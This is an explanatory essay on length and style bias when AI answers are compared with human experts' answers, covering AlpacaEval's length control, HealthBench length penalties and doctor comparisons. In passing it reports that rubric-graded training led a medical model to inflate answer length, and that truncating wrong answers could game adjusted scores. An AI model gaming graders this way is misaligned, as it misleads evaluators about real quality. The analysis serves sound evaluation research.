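Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers who work on language models and related software to write one research idea each, for $300 and a chance of a bonus. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote ideas, and it received the same topic descriptions, example and template as the researchers. The template had fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan, so researchers who would normally keep the fallback plan in their heads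 had to write it down.

The choice of topic could also have distorted the comparison, because a model might choose safe subjects that reviewers find dull. Each researcher therefore picked one of seven topics, and the system wrote an idea on the same topic.

Giving models and experts the same instructions doesn't guarantee similar answers. In the study of cancer questions by Chen, Parsa and colleagues, Claude's answers averaged 198 words despite a 125-word limit. A shared format can also suit one side better. For example, a test that asks for chatbot-style replies makes doctors write in a way they rarely do.

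When the model and the experts get the same instructions, the score measures how well each answers within the limits those instructions set. This is useful if the people who will use the answers would set the same limits.

### Rewriting the answers in one style

In style normalisation, a language model rewrites every answer, whether from an AI model or a human expert, in the same tone and layout, with instructions to keep the content.

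Si and colleagues added the rewriting step because they thought the template would leave clues, such as the more informal and engaging tone that people tend to use. In a small test after the rewriting, expert judges who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si also checked every human proposal to make sure the rewriting had preserved all its content.

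Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews and rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. They also rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm that difference. The normalisation makes it unlikely that tone or layout explains the higher novelty ratings.

Rewriting hid the source better than correcting typos, which still left reviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues able to recognise the source of about three quarters of the research plans. But 50% accuracy in a small test is weak evidence that judges can't recognise the source. With 50 judgements, for example, the margin of error would be ±14 points, so the judges' true accuracy could be over 60%. Automated graders may also now be able to recognise the source despite the rewriting, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with AI-edited text in the study by Desai and colleagues.

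The check on content also has a gap, because it would catch anything the rewriting removed but might miss something it added. Suppose an expert writes "warm gently until dissolved" and the rewritten version reads "warm to 40°C until dissolved". Nothing is missing, but the expert now gets credit for a temperature they never gave. In a stricter check, someone with no stake in the result would look for both additions and losses in the AI and human answers. Researchers could also have graders score the original and rewritten versions of some answers to measure how much the rewriting itself changes the scores.

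After style normalisation, the score measures how good the ideas are when the same writer has written them all up. The rewriting helps experts who write badly, which is fair in a test of what experts know but not in a test of whether a reader could use the expert's own text.

Rewriting also leaves most of the difference in length, because an answer with 20 points stays longer than one with five if the rewriting keeps them all. It also can't correct for unequal conditions. The AI system in this study generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Each human had ten days to write one idea.

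### Matching answers by length

Researchers can also leave the answers unedited and compare only pairs of similar length. *RPC-Bench* did this with answers from different models. Matching requires no formula, and the result is easy to understand.

When few pairs match, the win rate is imprecise. Suppose an expert and a model each answer 200 questions, but their answers are within 25% of each other in length on only 20. A win rate from those 20 pairs has a margin of error of about ±22 points, compared with ±7 for all 200.

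Those 20 questions are also unlikely to be typical. If experts write at length only when they know a subject well, the matched pairs contain the experts' best answers, and the model's win rate on them will understate its overall lead. The win rate will also understate the lead if the model is brief mainly when it has little to offer. Ayers and colleagues' analysis of the doctors' longest replies had the same problem.

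A better method is to have the model answer each question at several lengths and use the answer closest in length to the expert's. This keeps all 200 questions, but the model is then writing under a length limit, so the result means the same as a result from shared instructions.

### Estimating the effect of length with a regression

A regression is a statistical method that uses all the pairs and estimates how much length contributes to the result. In its simplest form:

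Log-odds of a model win = q + b × d

The odds of a win are the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Researchers write the log-odds as q + bd, where q is the difference in quality between the model and the experts, d is the difference in length, and b is the amount each unit of extra length adds to the log-odds. After estimating q and b, they set d to zero and convert the result back into a win rate.

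In an invented case, a model wins 65% of its comparisons with experts, and its answers are four times as long. Four times as long is two doublings, so d = 2. Suppose that b = 0.3 per doubling:

Log-odds of a 65% win rate = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

Contribution of length = 0.3 × 2 = 0.60

Log-odds at equal length = 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02

Log-odds of 0.02 correspond to a win rate of about 50%, so the adjustment removes the model's whole lead. The result depends heavily on b:

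| b per doubling | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 45% |

Like the statistical model in *Skewed Score*, the regression can't choose between these rows unless the difference in length varies from pair to pair.

The best-known version is for AlpacaEval, an automated test with 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction, and a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this regression to the grader's choices (they are a different group from the Dubois and colleagues behind *Skewed Score*):

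Log-odds = model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Each tested model has its own φ, which plays the same role as b. The tanh function flattens out as its input grows, so extra length matters progressively less: a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers drop the length term and average over all instructions. A model compared with itself still gets exactly 50%, and swapping the two sides still turns a 60% win rate into 40%.

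To test the method, they told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates for two of the models against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers:

| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
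| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. The adjustment cut that difference to about ten points. The rest could be because the concise answers left out something useful, or because the regression removed only part of the effect of length.

The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues acknowledged that Chatbot Arena's voters probably have biases too. Four months later, LMSYS, the organisation behind the site, controlled its own ranking for length and markdown, and the order changed (*Does style matter?*, 2024). The closer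 match therefore shows that adjusted AlpacaEval scores better predict public votes, but not that they are unaffected by style.

One weakness of the method that matters for comparisons with experts is that a developer could raise its model's adjusted score by cutting short the answers that the model was getting wrong anyway. Bad answers would then always be short, so the regression would attribute their losses to length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues limited this by making the regression favour small values of φ, so that it attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length.

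Experts can produce the same pattern without meaning to if they give up on hard questions, as some did at the UK's AI Security Institute. Adjusting for length with a regression could then count those losses as a penalty for brevity and credit the experts with knowledge they never showed. Researchers should look for abandoned answers before they adjust for length.

Controlling for one feature can also leave related ones in place. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied automated graders that tend to prefer answers in English to answers in other languages. This preference remained even between answers whose words the graders found equally easy to predict, so a preference for predictable text doesn't fully explain it. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, give a similar warning about adjusting Chatbot Arena scores for how positive an answer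 sounds. Positive answers may also be better, and the votes alone can't separate tone from quality.

AlpacaEval contains no human answers. To apply its method to experts, researchers would use the experts' answers as the baseline. The adjusted score would then estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as short as the experts'. If the model rarely writes answers that short, the estimate depends on the formula holding at lengths where there is almost no data.

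### Subtracting a fixed penalty

Win rates come from pairs, but a rubric scores each answer separately. OpenAI therefore uses a simpler adjustment for HealthBench, its set of medical tests with rubrics written by doctors:

Adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adjusts HealthBench scores, which are out of 100, for answer length. An answer of 2,000 characters (roughly 350 words) keeps its raw score, longer answers lose points and shorter answers gain them. The penalty c, in points per 500 characters, is 2.99 for the main HealthBench test, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. On HealthBench Professional, a 4,400-character answer is 2,400 characters over, so it loses 1.47 × 4.8, or about seven points.

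OpenAI set these penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how their scores rose with length. Varying length deliberately is an advantage over AlpacaEval's regression, which relies on whatever differences happen to occur. The penalty is also the same for every developer, so none can influence it by cutting answers short.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher raw score than GPT-5, 64.2 to 63.1. Its answers were longer, averaging 4,222 characters against 2,904, and after the adjustment it scored lower than GPT-5, 50.9 to 57.7.

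It can also affect how developers train their models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean technology company NAVER, describes a medical model trained with an automated grader that scored its answers against rubrics. NAVER tried two ways of scoring. In one, the grader checked each criterion separately and the points were added up. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score.

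| Scoring during training | HealthBench Professional, raw | Adjusted | HealthBench Hard, raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 68.30 | 44.57 | 56.19 | 3.82 |
| One overall score | 64.07 | 53.45 | 50.50 | 31.94 |

When the grader checked each criterion separately, the model learned to write answers about twice as long. These answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the version graded with a single overall score. The per-criterion version won on raw scores but lost badly after the adjustment. NAVER chose the single overall score.

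The 3.82 also shows that a straight-line penalty can give unreasonable results. The formula implies that those answers averaged nearly 8,700 characters. On the same test, a blank answer with a raw score of zero would gain 15.7 points for brevity and finish well ahead of a model that had earned more than half the available points. The penalty makes sense near the usual length of OpenAI's models' answers, but not for extremely short or long ones, and human experts may well write one or the other.

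The right size for the penalty also depends on the grader, because automated graders differ in how strongly they favour long answers. Other organisations don't all use the same grader. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.4 as the grader for HealthBench Professional in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, while NAVER used GPT-5-mini.

Because the penalty is linear, adjusting each answer and then averaging gives the same result as adjusting the average, unless researchers replace negative scores for single answers with zero. An answer that earns four points and loses seven should count as −3, and raising it to zero would cancel part of the penalty. *InclusionMed* avoids this by adjusting each answer first and limiting only the final average to the range from 0 to 100.

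### Doctors on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, along with a comparison of its models and doctors. The test has 525 conversations between a clinician and a chatbot about patient care, writing and documentation, or medical research. A doctor or model writes the next reply, and a grader scores it against a rubric that doctors wrote for that conversation.

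In a statement quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI said that the doctors answered tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. The doctors in Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO worked under much worse conditions, because they were generalists and could not look anything up. In the quoted passage, OpenAI doesn't mention whether its doctors could use AI.

These are the scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

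| Answers from | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a version of the chatbot for medical professionals that can search peer-reviewed research. It beat the doctors by 15.3 points, while GPT-5.4 on its own beat them by 4.4. The choice of conversations may have helped the doctors. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest ones. If those conversations were harder for models than for people, an ordinary sample would have given the models a larger lead.

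The 48.1 for GPT-5.4 is a length-adjusted score. In the GPT-5.5 card, the model's raw score is 51.9, for answers that averaged 3,308 characters. But neither the card nor The Decoder's article makes clear whether the doctors' 43.7 is adjusted too. If it is, the lead of 4.4 points stands. If it isn't, the table compares an adjusted score with a raw one, and the correct lead depends on how much the doctors wrote:

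| Average length of the doctors' answers (assumed) | Doctors' adjusted score if 43.7 is raw | GPT-5.4's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 250 characters | 48.8 | −0.7 |
| 500 characters | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 characters | 46.6 | +1.5 |
| 2,000 characters | 43.7 | +4.4 |
| 3,000 characters | 40.8 | +7.3 |

Five hundred characters is about 90 words, close to the 94-word average of the clinicians' answers in *WHBench*. If OpenAI's doctors wrote that little and their score is raw, adjusting it for length would tie them with GPT-5.4. But they had unlimited time and may have written much more. ChatGPT for Clinicians stays ahead of the doctors in every case, assuming its score is adjusted like those of the other OpenAI models, because the adjustment adds at most 5.9 points on this test, even to an empty answer.

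The choice of score can change whether a model beats the doctors. Without extended reasoning, NAVER's KMed-31B had a raw score of 50.20 on HealthBench Professional, well above the doctors' 43.7. Its answers averaged about 4,400 characters, and adjusting for length lowered its score to 43.10, just below the doctors'. The comparison with the doctors is only approximate because NAVER used a different grader.

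*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports a separate comparison. The doctors writing answers again had unlimited time and internet access, but this time OpenAI explicitly barred them from using AI. A second panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the doctors' on every criterion, including completeness and communication. OpenAI doesn't mention adjusting for length or give the lengths of the answers, so readers can't tell how much of the lead is associated with longer answers.

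### Whether to adjust for length at all

The main objection to these adjustments is that long answers often contain more useful information. If a model scores higher because it covers more of what the reader needs, adjusting for length removes part of its real advantage.

The disagreement is about whether length is a confounder or a mediator. A confounder affects both of the variables a study is trying to relate. If experts can choose their questions and pick the easy ones, for example, difficulty affects both who answers a question and how high the answer scores, so the experts look better than they are. Correcting for difficulty makes the comparison more accurate. For the same reason, Si and colleagues had the AI system write on the topics that the human researchers had chosen.

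A mediator is a step between cause and effect. In a comparison with experts, length is normally a mediator, because whether a person or a model writes an answer affects its length, which then affects the score. Length doesn't affect who the author is. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues use both words for length, sometimes within the same abstract, but their method treats it as a mediator.

Correcting for a mediator such as length changes what the score measures. The raw score shows which answers the graders preferred as written, including the effect of everything that came with the extra length. Statisticians call this the total effect of the author. The adjusted score estimates which answers the graders would have preferred if both had been equally long, which is called the controlled direct effect.

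Many readers want to know how the model would do if it lost its padding but kept its useful content, and neither the raw nor the adjusted win rate measures this. In the invented case with the 65% win rate, length contributed 0.60 to the log-odds. Suppose that 0.40 of this came from useful extra points and 0.20 from padding. Removing only the padding lowers the log-odds from 0.62 to 0.42, a win rate of about 60%, which is below the raw 65% and above the adjusted 50%. The regression can't estimate this figure because it counts characters without distinguishing useful content from padding.

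OpenAI's fixed penalty has the same limitation. A model may score better at a higher verbosity setting because it adds correct and relevant advice, and the penalty cancels the average gain from that advice along with the gain from padding.

There are still good reasons to adjust scores for length. The AlpacaEval experiment showed that a developer can raise a raw score just by telling its model to write more, and training against a rubric can have the same effect unintentionally. OpenAI also notes that needlessly long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians. The penalty in effect accounts for readers' time, although OpenAI based its size on how models' scores rise with length, not on how readers value their time.

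Which score to use depends on the decision. The adjusted score may suit a busy doctor, while the raw score is often more relevant in a safety test. A long answer that contains every step of a harmful procedure is dangerous even if it is tedious to read, and adjusting for length could make the model look safer than it is.

Researchers should report both scores and the average length of the answers on each side. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card already gives all three figures for its models. With the same three figures for the doctors, readers could tell how far GPT-5.4 was ahead of them. Researchers who adjust for length should also explain where their value of b or c came from and how uncertain it is, since a small change in that value can change who wins.

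If the model wins on one score and loses on the other, more statistical analysis of the same answers won't show which result to believe. The researchers then need to pad the experts' answers or shorten the model's, as in the *OpenScholar* study, and have new graders compare them.
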